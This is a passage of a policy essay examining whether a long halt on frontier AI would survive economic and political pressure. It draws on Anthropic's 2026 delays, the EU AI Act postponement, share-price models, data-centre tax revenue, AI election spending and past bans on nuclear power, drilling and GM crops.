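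Access returned in stages. On June 26 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, writing that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, according to Tech Policy Press. The government removed the controls on June 30, after what *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) describes as a national security review. Fable 5 returned the next day.

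According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had in the meantime trained a new filter that stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Government researchers tested the filter. Anthropic also promised officials early access to future models, staff to help with testing and a share of its computing power.

The protests may have helped, but Anthropic also had a specific fix to offer the government. A company under a long halt would not, because it would have to show that it could control superintelligence, and nobody knows how to do that, even given twenty years. Lobbying to change the rule would be more realistic than complying with it.

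### Anthropic's delay of its next model

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that the delay did not affect any existing model, so customers lost only some weeks of access to a future one.

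Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when trading opened after the announcement, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The company had been on the stock market for less than two weeks. Nolan reports no reaction from customers.

The rise is weak evidence that investors would tolerate a halt. Rumours that Anthropic had found new ways to break encryption had spread over the same weekend and may have moved the price. Amodei could also resume training whenever he chose, and he was not proposing to stop for good. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that, in the same essay, he called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. Investors may well have expected the company to lose very little.

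Still, Anthropic gave up some weeks of its lead while its competitors were free to continue. Such a delay should worry shareholders more than an equally short one that applied to everyone, yet the price did not fall.

### Competitiveness and the EU's postponed rules

Salvini's concern about a gap with the rest of Europe and Amodei's fear of authoritarian states both reflect the argument that a country that restrains AI will fall behind those that don't. This argument has already weakened AI rules in the United States. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), President Trump delayed an order that would have set up voluntary reporting of advanced AI releases because he did not want to threaten the American lead over China, then signed a weaker version a few weeks later. Yet within two weeks of the signing, his administration forced the withdrawal of two of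 the country's most advanced models over a reported security flaw. Fear of China evidently did not stop officials from restraining AI once they believed they had found a particular danger.

In Europe, the argument helped to postpone a law that governments had already passed. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies to document how their high-risk AI systems work, manage the risks and keep people in charge of them. The systems it classes as high-risk include software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus delayed these requirements.

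| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Uses such as hiring, credit and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, did much to build the case for delay. In a 2024 report on European competitiveness, he wrote that real disposable income per person had grown almost twice as fast in the United States as in the EU since 2000, and blamed much of the gap on Europe's weakness in technology. A year later he called for a pause in the rules for high-risk AI until their drawbacks were better understood. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission for a two-year delay. They said unclear and overlapping rules would make it harder for Europe to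 compete.

The Commission replied that there would be no pause, but in November it proposed one. By then the bodies writing the detailed standards that companies would need were running late, which gave it a technical reason for the delay. It also said that its wider package of digital reforms would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The amendment took effect in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

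The cost of the AI Act had been in dispute for years. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation of technology, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and that a small company with one high-risk system might pay up to €400,000. Researchers who had worked on the study behind those figures replied that the think tank had misread their work. They had expected many companies to meet some requirements already, and only a minority of AI systems to count as high-risk.

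More than 120 civil society groups and trade unions opposed the Commission's package, arguing that it would strip people of protections to benefit large technology companies. A delay leaves job applicants and borrowers exposed to unfair automated decisions for longer, and it penalises companies that prepared on time. In his report, Draghi also blamed Europe's slow growth on expensive energy and scarce venture capital, which delaying the AI Act does not fix.

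The delay of the AI Act's high-risk duties is better evidence that people will campaign over gains they have not yet had than any of the short interruptions. The duties had not begun, so companies were objecting mostly to future costs and to business they feared losing. They got the delay within about two years of the Act becoming law.

But the campaign depended on a comparison with American incomes, which would be far less persuasive if the United States had stopped too. The comparison would become persuasive again if one large country stayed outside the treaty or if people suspected a member of cheating. Campaigners might then demand stricter enforcement instead of an end to the halt, though there is little historical reason to assume they would.

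The EU also postponed its rules without abandoning them, and the amendment added a ban on AI apps that produce fake nude images of real people. Legislators delayed duties whose benefits few voters could see, but banned something whose harm everybody understood. A halt aimed at preventing extinction would fall between the two, because the danger is easy to describe but nobody would see the harm it prevented if it worked.

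### Why decades would differ from weeks

The quiet reaction to Anthropic's delay was to be expected whether or not people mind forgone gains. The household that would lose $250,000 over thirty years, if growth were one percentage point lower each year, would lose about 70 cents over a 19-day halt and about $3 over six weeks. Few people would notice such small sums, let alone protest.

Bertomeu and colleagues note that Italians widely expected ChatGPT to return, although nobody knew when. A programmer who expects a tool back next month can put off a difficult job or connect through another country. She has no reason to retrain, and her employer has no reason to move abroad or pay for a campaign against the ban. In a halt of unknown length, people would have to decide whether to take these steps, and their choices would affect who was still pressing to end it ten years later.

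The type of loss would also be different, because a halt that left existing models alone would cause little disruption. The GitHub studies partly measured disruption, since Italian programmers lost a tool overnight and had to rearrange their work. But ChatGPT in early 2023 was weak and unreliable by today's standards, so if a government withdrew current models, even for a month, the protest would probably be stronger than it was in Italy.

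No government had to defend any of these restrictions at a national election, and no opposition party had time to build a programme around repeal. The EU's high-risk rules had been law for longer, but politicians postponed them before anyone could find out whether companies would have adapted to them.

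## Firms, investors and regions: who stands to lose and how they lobby

Investors would feel a halt long before households did. A share price reflects the profits investors expect for years ahead, so it falls as soon as they learn those profits won't come. In May 2026 Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, published a model of what a pause would do to share prices. He wanted to protect his own savings and predict how strongly people would oppose a pause.

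### How far share prices might fall

McCluskey imagines that by late 2027 governments see AI as somewhat more dangerous than nuclear weapons. An international agency then enforces drastic limits for two years from the start of 2028. During those two years, companies cut spending on training by 90% and AI capabilities improve at a fifth of their normal speed. Regulation keeps progress after that at half the unregulated rate. In the median case, the S&P 500 index of large American companies falls by 27.8% at once, a loss of about $20 trillion.

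| Group | Value before the pause | Immediate fall | Still down after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI labs | $3 trillion | 69% | 64% |
| Chip makers | $8 trillion | 56% | 50% |
| Companies selling AI applications | $4 trillion | 44% | 34% |
| Large cloud companies (Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) | $22 trillion | 34% | 24% |
| Other companies in the index | $35 trillion | 12% | 0.6% |

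The index falls by 27.5% if the pause lasts one year and only slightly more, 29.6%, if it lasts four. Investors therefore take nearly all of their loss at the start, whereas the household in the growth models bears about a third of its thirty-year loss in the last five years.

This result depends partly on the assumption that regulation slows AI after the pause, however short the pause was. The strictness of those later rules matters more than the pause's length. The index falls by 24.5% if the rules let AI progress at 75% of the unregulated rate, and by 30.3% if they let it progress at only 30%. The model ends in 2040, so it cannot estimate the effect of a halt that lasts decades. Such a halt would presumably cause a deeper fall, but most of the fall would still come when investors first believed the halt would happen. If governments instead announced a short pause and kept extending it,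 each unexpected extension would cause a new loss, and shareholders would have a reason to campaign before every decision.

McCluskey calls some of the assumptions "fairly arbitrary". The boldest, his guess at what markets will believe in 2028, is that economic growth without a pause would reach 30% a year by 2040. AI companies would then earn $200 trillion that year, far more than the world economy produces today. Investors who expected growth closer to the 3.5% in the economists' rapid scenario would have much less to lose. When McCluskey varies the two most influential assumptions together (how much growth depends on AI, and how much AI's value depends on new training), the fall ranges from 19% to 36%.

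Even this range may be too narrow, because the model's output includes an implied loss of $840 trillion in the value of AI companies, more than eleven times the value of the entire index. The headline percentages must therefore depend heavily on how the model scales that number down. They are best read as one informed investor's guess that the fall would be large but smaller than the worst crashes of the past century.

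McCluskey expects only "medium-sized political pressures to weaken the pause", and expects voters who fear for their jobs to push to keep it. Companies outside AI would have little reason to keep fighting the pause, because they recover almost all of their share of the $20 trillion loss within a year. In the model, interest rates in 2029 are also lower with a pause, at about 7% instead of 11%, because AI companies borrow less. The lower rates would benefit people with mortgages and governments with large debts.

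Opposition could start well before a treaty. McCluskey thinks even a debate about a pause could hurt AI shares, and he had already begun selling some of his. Fear of a crash may therefore do more to prevent a halt than to end one, because a government that had accepted the crash would already have suffered much of the political damage.

### Savers, lenders and the wider economy

Many more people have acquired a stake in frontier AI since McCluskey wrote. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares when it went public in November 2026 and was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). By December 4 the shares were about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune, which implies a value of around $2.2 trillion. A 69% fall from that value would cost Anthropic's shareholders $1.5 trillion.

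Most savers are exposed through funds. Seven technology companies make up 35% of the American stock market, according to *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), a Vanderbilt University paper on how Congress should respond to a collapse in AI investment. Pension funds, life insurers and 401(k) accounts (the retirement accounts many American employers offer) also invest in private credit funds, which lend to data-centre developers. In McCluskey's median case, someone with $100,000 of retirement savings in an S&P 500 fund would lose $27,800 at once and still be down $17,600 a year later.

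This loss would meet both of Pierson's conditions for voters to punish a government, because they would see it on their pension statements and know which treaty had caused it. Forgone growth meets neither condition. A government that started a halt should therefore expect the risk of punishment by the general public to be highest in the first year.

It is less clear whether the anger would last. After the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, seven in ten 401(k) accounts lost at least a fifth of their value, and the Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares took 15 years to regain its peak. Unlike those savers, people who lost money under a halt would have a treaty to blame. But many might settle for help with their losses, and those who moved their money into other companies would no longer gain much if AI development resumed.

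Lenders also stand to lose. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank of England warned that AI financing was becoming "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The financing is circular because chip makers and cloud companies invest in AI developers, which spend the money on chips and cloud services. If a halt left a developer unable to pay its bills, its suppliers would lose both a customer and an investment.

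The biggest cloud companies could probably still repay their bonds from their other businesses, but smaller operators that had borrowed to build training centres might be unable to. Ramzanali contrasts a crash that stays mostly within AI, like the dot-com crash, with one that spreads through lenders to the whole economy, as in 2008. McCluskey allows for a brief panic but not for a banking crisis. If a halt caused a banking crisis, opposition to the halt would be much stronger than he expects, though governments could rescue lenders without letting anyone train a stronger model.

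The end of data-centre construction would do less damage by itself. The economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that construction has so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market gains. His estimate is a better guide to what a halt would cost than the figure Ramzanali cites, that AI investment accounted for over 90% of American growth in the first half of 2025, because Furman allows for imports, on which most of the money is spent. Even 0.6% is small compared with the fall of about 4% in American output during the recession of 2007 to 2009.

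All of these losses depend on the boom still going when the halt begins. If AI shares had already crashed for other reasons, investors would have less to lose, and governments would find a halt easier to start.

### Places that depend on data centres

Loudoun County in Virginia, near Washington, has the world's largest concentration of data centres. It expects them to pay $1.3 billion in taxes in 2027, according to the Royal Examiner's *As Virginia Officials Weigh Data Center Pushback*. That is about $3,000 for each of its roughly 440,000 residents. The Loudoun Coalition, a local civic group, puts the industry's share of local taxes at 45% in its *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026). The revenue has helped the county cut its property tax rate repeatedly. Rizer (2025), in *Workloads, Watts, and Where They Land*, calculates that the cuts since 2012 save the average homeowner about $3,531 a year.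 Rizer runs the county's economic development office and spent years recruiting the industry. The county also credits data centres and related businesses with more than 12,000 jobs, according to SDI Alliance's *Loudon Tax Incentives*.

A ban on training would not close most of these buildings. Rizer explains that training tends to go to giant campuses with abundant power, while the computers that run finished models sit closer to users. Loudoun's data centres also handle a lot of ordinary internet traffic. Campuses built largely for training, such as the one OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, would be at greater risk.

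Loudoun is vulnerable because it taxes the computers inside its data centers at $4.15 per $100 of value, compared with about 80 cents for land and buildings. Computers lose value quickly, so if companies bought fewer new ones, revenue would probably start falling within a few years even if every building stayed in use. DatacenterDynamics reported that officials have proposed a reserve fund for such a fall, starting at around $73 million. That would replace about three weeks of the revenue expected in 2027.

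Many residents want fewer data centres, even though they would notice if their property taxes went back up. In October 2026 Amazon dropped a project in Ashburn that residents and elected officials had been fighting (Alnwick, 2026, *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus*). On November 17 Loudoun County's supervisors voted to stop considering new applications temporarily. *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications* (Yurrita, 2026) gives the length as ten months, while *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months* (Cornfield, 2026) gives it as twelve. The county's latest budget already assumes that the building boom will end.

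Opposition to data centres extends well beyond Virginia. In the November 2026 elections, voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Isabel Miller, 2026) reports that nearly 80% voted against them in an advisory referendum in Joliet, Illinois.

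These voters were not asking for a halt on frontier AI. In Virginia, at least, residents complain mainly about noise, water and electricity. They were also refusing unbuilt projects, which is much easier than giving up taxes a county already spends. Loudoun paused new applications and kept the revenue from its existing sites. The same residents might welcome a halt that stopped construction, then turn against it if it emptied data centers whose taxes already funded their schools.

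People who benefit from data-centre taxes do not necessarily defend the industry. Henrico County, near Richmond, uses the revenue to help first-time buyers afford a home. One buyer who received this help, a single mother named Yvettrise Hoskie, told the Virginia Mercury that she had no strong feelings for or against data centres.

Business groups are more reliable allies. In 2026 Virginia's legislators argued for months over whether to keep a sales tax exemption that saves data-centre companies about $1.6 billion a year. They kept it but added an electricity tax that could raise up to $600 million a year, according to Burke Connection's *$207B Virginia Budget with Landmark Data Center Tax*. Howard, the head of Loudoun's chamber of commerce, objected even to that tax, arguing in *Virginia Should Not Balance Its Budget on One Industry* that it sent a troubling message to employers. The industry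 kept most of its tax benefit while the public was turning against it.

### What AI money achieved in the 2026 elections

The AI industry has done less well in elections. Its main tools are super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to Stan. They fell into two rival camps.

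The group Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants light national rules that override state AI laws. The founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz gave it $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. By June 2026, groups favouring safeguards had spent nearly $28 million and their opponents $22 million, Fortune (2026) reported.

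The two sides fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In November's competitive races, Leading the Future spent the most, $4.8 million, supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the seat.

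Other close races went no better. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counts AI committees together with those of the cryptocurrency industry, which spent more. Their side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to produce a result. In a later article, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) explains that such committees can still advertise high success rates because they give modest sums to candidates who are certain to win, partly to reward loyalty. Leading the Future copied its structure from the main crypto network and spent most of its general-election money on safe seats.

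A committee that buys loyalty in this way may influence legislation without changing any election result, so lost races are not proof that the money was wasted. But the industry's record in Congress is also poor. Attempts there to limit state AI laws failed twice in 2025 despite industry support, according to NOTUS, a news outlet that covers Washington. That December, President Trump, who was sympathetic to the companies, gave them part of what they wanted by signing an order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2026 that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

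The industry would surely spend much more to fight a halt. Five cloud companies planned capital spending of about $700 billion in 2026, or $79 million roughly every hour. If AI's owners spent 0.1 per cent of the loss, which McCluskey puts at $20 trillion, on politics, that would be $20 billion, more than the total spent on the 2024 American federal elections.

Heavy spending on lobbying may not achieve much while voters are paying attention. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that anger over data centres helped Democrats win Congress, and an expensive campaign by unpopular companies might give opponents something to campaign against. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in a 2011 book that business usually gets its way on technical questions the public ignores, and much less often on prominent ones. A halt would be very prominent in its first year.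 Ten years later, a proposal to raise the computation limit or exempt another kind of model might attract almost no attention outside the industry.

A halt might also end the split in the industry. Anthropic funds campaigns for stronger safeguards, but Amodei has called a pause undesirable, and a halt would stop Anthropic's main business as well as OpenAI's. If Anthropic joined the opposition, it could argue for strict regulation instead of a halt. The polls described earlier suggest that strict regulation would be far more popular than a return to no rules.

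### Who would still be lobbying after twenty years

Frontier labs would have the most to lose relative to their size and would probably be the first to drop out of the campaign to end the halt. After the dot-com bubble burst, about 4,800 of the 7,000 to 10,000 internet companies founded in the boom had vanished by mid-2003, and 200,000 people in Silicon Valley had lost their jobs. Labs could sell access to existing models for a while, but political theory suggests that their researchers would leave for other work.

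But the labs hold only a small part of the total stake. One year into McCluskey's pause, they account for about 15% of the remaining loss in the index. Chip makers account for 31% and the large cloud companies for 41%. Both groups could stay in business on permitted work and keep paying lobbyists.

Companies that lose money under the halt might not ask for it to end. A chip maker under a production cap would profit straight away from a higher cap, while ending the treaty would need agreement in Washington and Beijing. Cloud companies would want permission to run larger groups of chips or train bigger specialised models. Both would depend on inspectors and licences, so they would risk harming themselves by openly attacking the agreement. Their pressure would be more likely to loosen the limits gradually than to end the halt, which could be just as dangerous if it let someone train a much stronger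 model.

Shareholders who sold after the crash would have no further stake in the outcome, but the people who bought from them would. If a lab's shares had fallen by 69%, a full recovery would more than triple the buyer's money. Hedge funds made a similar bet after the American government took over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. They bought the shares cheaply and spent years suing and lobbying for the government to release the companies. Bill Ackman, whose fund invested in 2013, was still campaigning in 2025. Investors can evidently keep up such pressure for more than a decade, though in this case it had not succeeded by then.

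Regions would probably lose interest in ending the halt once they found another use for their sites. Loudoun's data centres took over buildings and fibre-optic cables that the dot-com bust had left unused, according to NOTUS's *How Northern Virginia Became ‘Data Center Alley’*. The county did not need the old internet companies back once it had found a more profitable replacement, which took over a decade. A training campus far from any city would be harder to fill, but its power connection might attract a factory.

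Ramzanali suggests that, after a crash, the government should turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud. This would give regions some revenue and researchers cheap computing. But under a halt, it would also keep large groups of AI chips working, which would help preserve a compute overhang.

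## Long bans on other technologies: which ended, which lasted and why

Many governments have banned a useful technology for years or decades while other countries continued to use it. These bans were far smaller than a halt on frontier AI would be, but some lasted long enough to show whether the people who lost out kept objecting.

| Ban | In force | Estimated cost | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
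| Sweden: no new reactors, old ones to close | 1980 to 2010 | No agreed figure | State taking 60% of a company that plans three reactors |
| Belgium: no new reactors, old ones to close | 2003 to 2025 | No agreed figure | Two reactors running, state negotiating to buy all seven |
| Germany: all reactors to close | Since 2011, complete in 2023 | €3–8 billion a year | No reactors, no plan to return |
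| Austria: no nuclear power | Since 1978 | One finished plant that never ran | Ban in the constitution |
| United States: no drilling off most coasts | 1981 to 2008 | About 200,000 barrels a day by 2030 | Atlantic and Pacific still without new leases at the end of 2025 |
| New Zealand: no new offshore exploration | 2018 to 2025 | NZ$7.9 billion in government revenue | New permits allowed |
| South Australia: no genetically modified (GM) food crops | 2004 to 2020 | A$33 million over 15 years | Ended, except on Kangaroo Island |
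| Tasmania: no GM crops | Since 2001 | No agreed figure | In force until 2029 |
| European Union: no new GM approvals, then very few | Since 1998 | €443–929 million a year to farmers | Older GM crops rare, easier rules agreed for gene-edited plants |
| United States: no supersonic civil flight over land | Since 1973 | No agreed figure | President ordered repeal in 2025, no airliner in service |

The figures measure different things, so they can be compared only roughly. New Zealand's ban lasted seven years, but it is a pure case of a forgone gain because the country gave up oil and gas that had not yet been discovered.

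### Nuclear power

Swedes voted on nuclear power in March 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island. All three options on the ballot would have phased it out, and parliament set 2010 as the deadline. But Sweden brought six more reactors into service by 1985, doubling its fleet to twelve. From 1987 the law forbade anyone to draw up plans or estimate costs for another one. Critics called this the "thought ban", and it is the closest of these examples to the limits on research in the draft AI treaty.

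Sweden's parliament gave up the 2010 deadline for closing all nuclear reactors in 1997, and the government forced only two to close. In 2010 a centre-right government, in office since 2006, won a vote to allow replacement reactors by 174 to 172. The Centre Party, which had led the campaign against nuclear power in the 1970s, accepted this as part of a deal on climate policy.

Nobody built a reactor after that. Electricity was cheap, and owners closed four old reactors between 2015 and 2020 because they were losing money. Interest returned when energy prices rose in 2022 and a new government offered to share the costs. In June 2026 the state decided to take 60% of Videberg Kraft, which plans three small reactors near Ringhals, according to World Nuclear News' *Swedish state taking majority stake in Videberg Kraft* (2026). The parties forming the next government agreed in November to keep this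 policy, according to Cunnane's *New Swedish government to maintain nuclear focus* (2026).

Belgium's nuclear phase-out law remained in force until 2025, although parliament had already postponed some closures. The Greens had pushed for the law, which was passed in 2003, required reactors to close at a fixed age and banned new ones. They were in government again in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine and energy prices soared. That government agreed to keep the two newest reactors running for ten more years, but it would not repeal the law because the Greens were in the coalition, according to The Brussels Times' *'A new energy era'*.

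Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out after the Greens left government. Two parties in the next coalition, the French-speaking liberals and the Flemish nationalists, had wanted repeal for years. Parliament approved it in May 2025 by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions, according to World Nuclear News' *Belgium reverses phase-out policy as Denmark reconsiders nuclear*. Belga News Agency's *Belgium abandons nuclear exit plans* reports that only the Greens voted against it.

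The vote came too late to save most of the fleet. Two more reactors closed later that year, leaving two of the original seven. Politicians also ended the ban while Engie, the French company that owns most of the fleet, was trying to leave the Belgian nuclear industry. Engie has been negotiating since April 2026 to sell all its Belgian reactors to the state, and *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that in November the two sides still disagreed about the price.

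### Why Germany did not turn back

In Germany, a government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed in 2000 to phase out nuclear power gradually. The power companies lobbied against the phase-out for a decade, and in 2010 a new centre-right government gave their reactors several more years. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel ordered a three-month moratorium on the oldest plants. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* cites this moratorium as an example of a temporary stop that became permanent. Eight reactors never restarted, and the country's last three closed in April 2023.

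The best-known estimate of the cost comes from the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha. They used data from 2011 to 2019 and a machine-learning model to work out how power stations would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity. *Nuclear phase-out* (Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi, 2025) gives Jarvis and his colleagues' estimate of the social cost as €3–8 billion a year, mainly from deaths caused by air pollution.

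The German cost was between €36 and €96 a year for each resident, or at most about a quarter of one per cent of the country's output. If a halt on frontier AI lowered growth by one percentage point, the income gap would pass that level in about three months. The German cost was also hard to see, because no family could know whether a relative's fatal heart attack was one of the extra deaths.

The yearly damage probably shrank, too. Loiacono and colleagues compared Germany with a weighted mix of European countries that had kept nuclear power. Germany's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were higher than the mix's for about six years, then began to converge, and by 2023 the difference had gone. Germany had built wind and solar power faster. Emissions are an imperfect measure of deaths, but both come largely from burning coal. Opponents of the nuclear exit also had little reason to campaign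 on electricity prices. Early studies predicted that the exit would raise wholesale prices by 4 to 12%, while later analyses of actual prices found a smaller effect or none.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine was then the kind of shock that could have reversed Germany's nuclear exit, and public opinion did change. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD in April 2023, 59% of Germans called the exit wrong and 34% called it right. Yet the government kept the last three reactors open for only three and a half extra months.

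Unlike in Belgium, the owners of Germany's nuclear plants had stopped asking to run them longer. In 2021 the chief executive of E.ON told a newspaper that the debate "comes much too late and doesn't help anybody", according to Clean Energy Wire's *German nuclear power operators reject calls to keep running plants longer*. The other two operators, RWE and EnBW, agreed. In November 2024 S&P Global quoted RWE's chief executive, Markus Krebber, as saying that Germany had "passed that point".

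Their reasons were practical. Clean Energy Wire's *Germany’s former reactor operators lukewarm on Merz’s nuclear “dismantling moratorium” idea* reports that the law requires owners to start dismantling a reactor as soon as it closes. EnBW said reversing the work would take many years and enormous investment, and RWE pointed to missing staff. Each month of dismantling therefore made restarting the reactors less attractive to the companies that would have had to do it.

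Friedrich Merz, who became German chancellor in 2025, told business leaders in January 2026 that the country's exit from nuclear power had been a "serious strategic mistake", according to Foro Nuclear's *Germany's Chancellor Merz says the nuclear phaseout was a "huge mistake"*. Two months later he said the exit was irreversible. According to DW's *Germany won't return to nuclear power, chancellor says* (2026), Merz's Social Democrat coalition partners oppose a return, so he would need votes from the far-right Alternative for Germany, with which he refuses to work.

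Several former heads of German nuclear plants are among those still pressing for a return. In June 2026 they wrote to Merz that a restart was technically feasible. They conceded, as World Nuclear News reports in *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026), that under present rules the operators have "no interest in resuming reactor operation", but argued that other investors would come if the law allowed it. They relied on a study by two pro-nuclear groups, which found that Germany could modernise up to 14 reactors, but nobody has offered to pay for modernising one.

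Germany may still change course. Heatmap News' *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) treats Germany as the main open question after conservative parties that want to keep Spain's reactors won the election there in late November. Heatmap News notes that energy did not decide the Spanish vote, but a change of government may save the reactors anyway because they are still running.

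### Austria's forty-eight years

In November 1978, Austria held a referendum on whether to start its first nuclear plant, which had already been built at Zwentendorf on the Danube. The "no" side won with 50.5% of the vote, a margin of about 30,000 votes. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some people may have voted against him more than against the plant. Parliament banned nuclear power a month later.

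The result stood, though it was close enough to seem easy to overturn. Industry and the main trade unions wanted the plant, and in 1980 more than 400,000 people signed a petition to reopen the question. The owners kept the plant ready for several years at considerable expense. They gave up in 1985, a year before the Chernobyl disaster, when a final attempt in parliament fell short of a two-thirds majority.

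After that the opposition almost vanished. Parliament wrote the ban into the constitution in 1999, and Austria later sued the European Commission for approving British subsidies to a new reactor. The energy shock of 2022 did not revive the idea of repeal. Austria gets more than half of its electricity from rivers, can import the rest when it needs to, and has no nuclear companies that would gain from repeal.

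### Oil and gas

American offshore drilling is a useful test of the earlier worry that regular renewal gives a ban's opponents a scheduled chance to end it. In 1981 Congress forbade the Interior Department to spend money on selling drilling rights off part of California. It put a similar clause in every annual budget, and widened it until it covered most of the Atlantic and Pacific coasts. President George H. W. Bush added a presidential ban in 1990. The oil industry could challenge the congressional ban every year, but failed to end it for more than a quarter of a century.

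In July 2008 oil reached a record $147 a barrel, and petrol cost over $4 a gallon. Gallup had found in May that 57% of Americans favoured drilling in areas then off limits. President George W. Bush lifted the presidential ban, and his party made drilling a theme of its election campaign. The Democrats who controlled Congress let their own ban lapse at the end of September rather than defend it a few weeks before the election. The need for renewal had not weakened the ban in ordinary years, but after the price shock opponents could end it just by blocking renewal.

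The forgone oil could hardly have lowered prices. In 2007 the US Energy Information Administration calculated that opening these waters would add about 200,000 barrels a day by 2030, roughly 1% of American consumption. Petrol had fallen below $2 a gallon by December 2008, before anyone had drilled a well there.

The reopening has changed little. In March 2010 President Obama proposed drilling off the south-eastern coast. Three weeks later the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers, and Obama later withdrew the plan. In November 2025 the Trump administration proposed new sales of drilling leases off California.

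New Zealand's ban on new offshore oil and gas exploration permits ended mainly because voters elected a new government. Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern announced the ban in April 2018 to limit climate change and kept existing permits in place. Officials put the likely loss of government revenue at NZ$7.9 billion by 2050, with a range of NZ$1.2 billion to NZ$23.5 billion. A study for the industry estimated that the economy would lose NZ$28 billion. Both estimates depend on guesses about what companies would have found.

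The National Party promised to end the ban and came to power in 2023. In August 2024 a gas shortage and low water in hydroelectric lakes drove up electricity prices, and some factories closed. Ministers blamed the ban, but a new offshore field often takes a decade to develop, so permits issued after 2018 could have supplied little gas by then. Parliament ended the ban in July 2025. The government also set aside NZ$200 million to invest in gas fields, which suggests it doubted companies would return without help.

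In both countries, people blamed a ban on future supply for a shortage it had not caused. People could blame a halt on AI in the same way after a pandemic or a deep recession.

### Engineered crops

South Australia is the only case here in which a figure for the accumulated loss clearly helped to end a ban. The state banned GM food crops in 2004, partly in the hope that buyers would pay more for its grain. Neighbouring Victoria began growing GM canola in 2008, and South Australian farmers could compare results across the border. Farmers' organisations in South Australia spent years asking for the same right.

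A Liberal government took office in 2018 and asked the economist Kym Anderson to review South Australia's ban on genetically modified (GM) crops. Anderson found that the ban had cost canola growers at least A$33 million since 2004, and that the state's grain had earned no general price premium. The state's upper house blocked the first attempt at repeal. The two main parties then agreed on a repeal bill, which passed in 2020 and let local councils apply to stay GM-free. Eleven applied, and the minister refused them all. Kangaroo Island, which sells non-GM canola to Japanese buyers, kept its ban.

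The loss Anderson calculated comes to about A$1.30 a year for each South Australian. German voters did nothing about a yearly cost many times larger per head. But in South Australia an organised group pressed the issue, and a new government was already inclined to listen. The review gave that government a public reason to act.

Tasmania still has its ban on GM crops, which it extended in 2019 for ten years. It grows little canola and no cotton, the two main GM crops in Australia, so its farmers lose less from the ban. Beekeepers, fruit growers and other exporters value the state's reputation for natural food. As policy feedback would predict, they defend the ban because they have built part of their business on it.

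European Union governments stopped approving GM crops in 1998, amid public anger over mad cow disease and other food scares. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the delays at the World Trade Organization, and approvals resumed in 2004, two years before the three countries won their case. But farmers gained little, because most approvals covered imports, and a 2015 law let each country ban cultivation. European farmers still plant only one GM crop on any scale, an insect-resistant maize grown mostly in Spain.

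Julian Park and colleagues at the University of Reading estimated in 2011 that European farmers were giving up €443–929 million a year by not growing genetically modified crops, or one or two euros per resident. The seed companies, which had more at stake, eventually left. BASF moved the headquarters of its plant science business from Germany to North Carolina in 2012, and Monsanto withdrew its applications to grow new genetically modified crops in Europe the following year.

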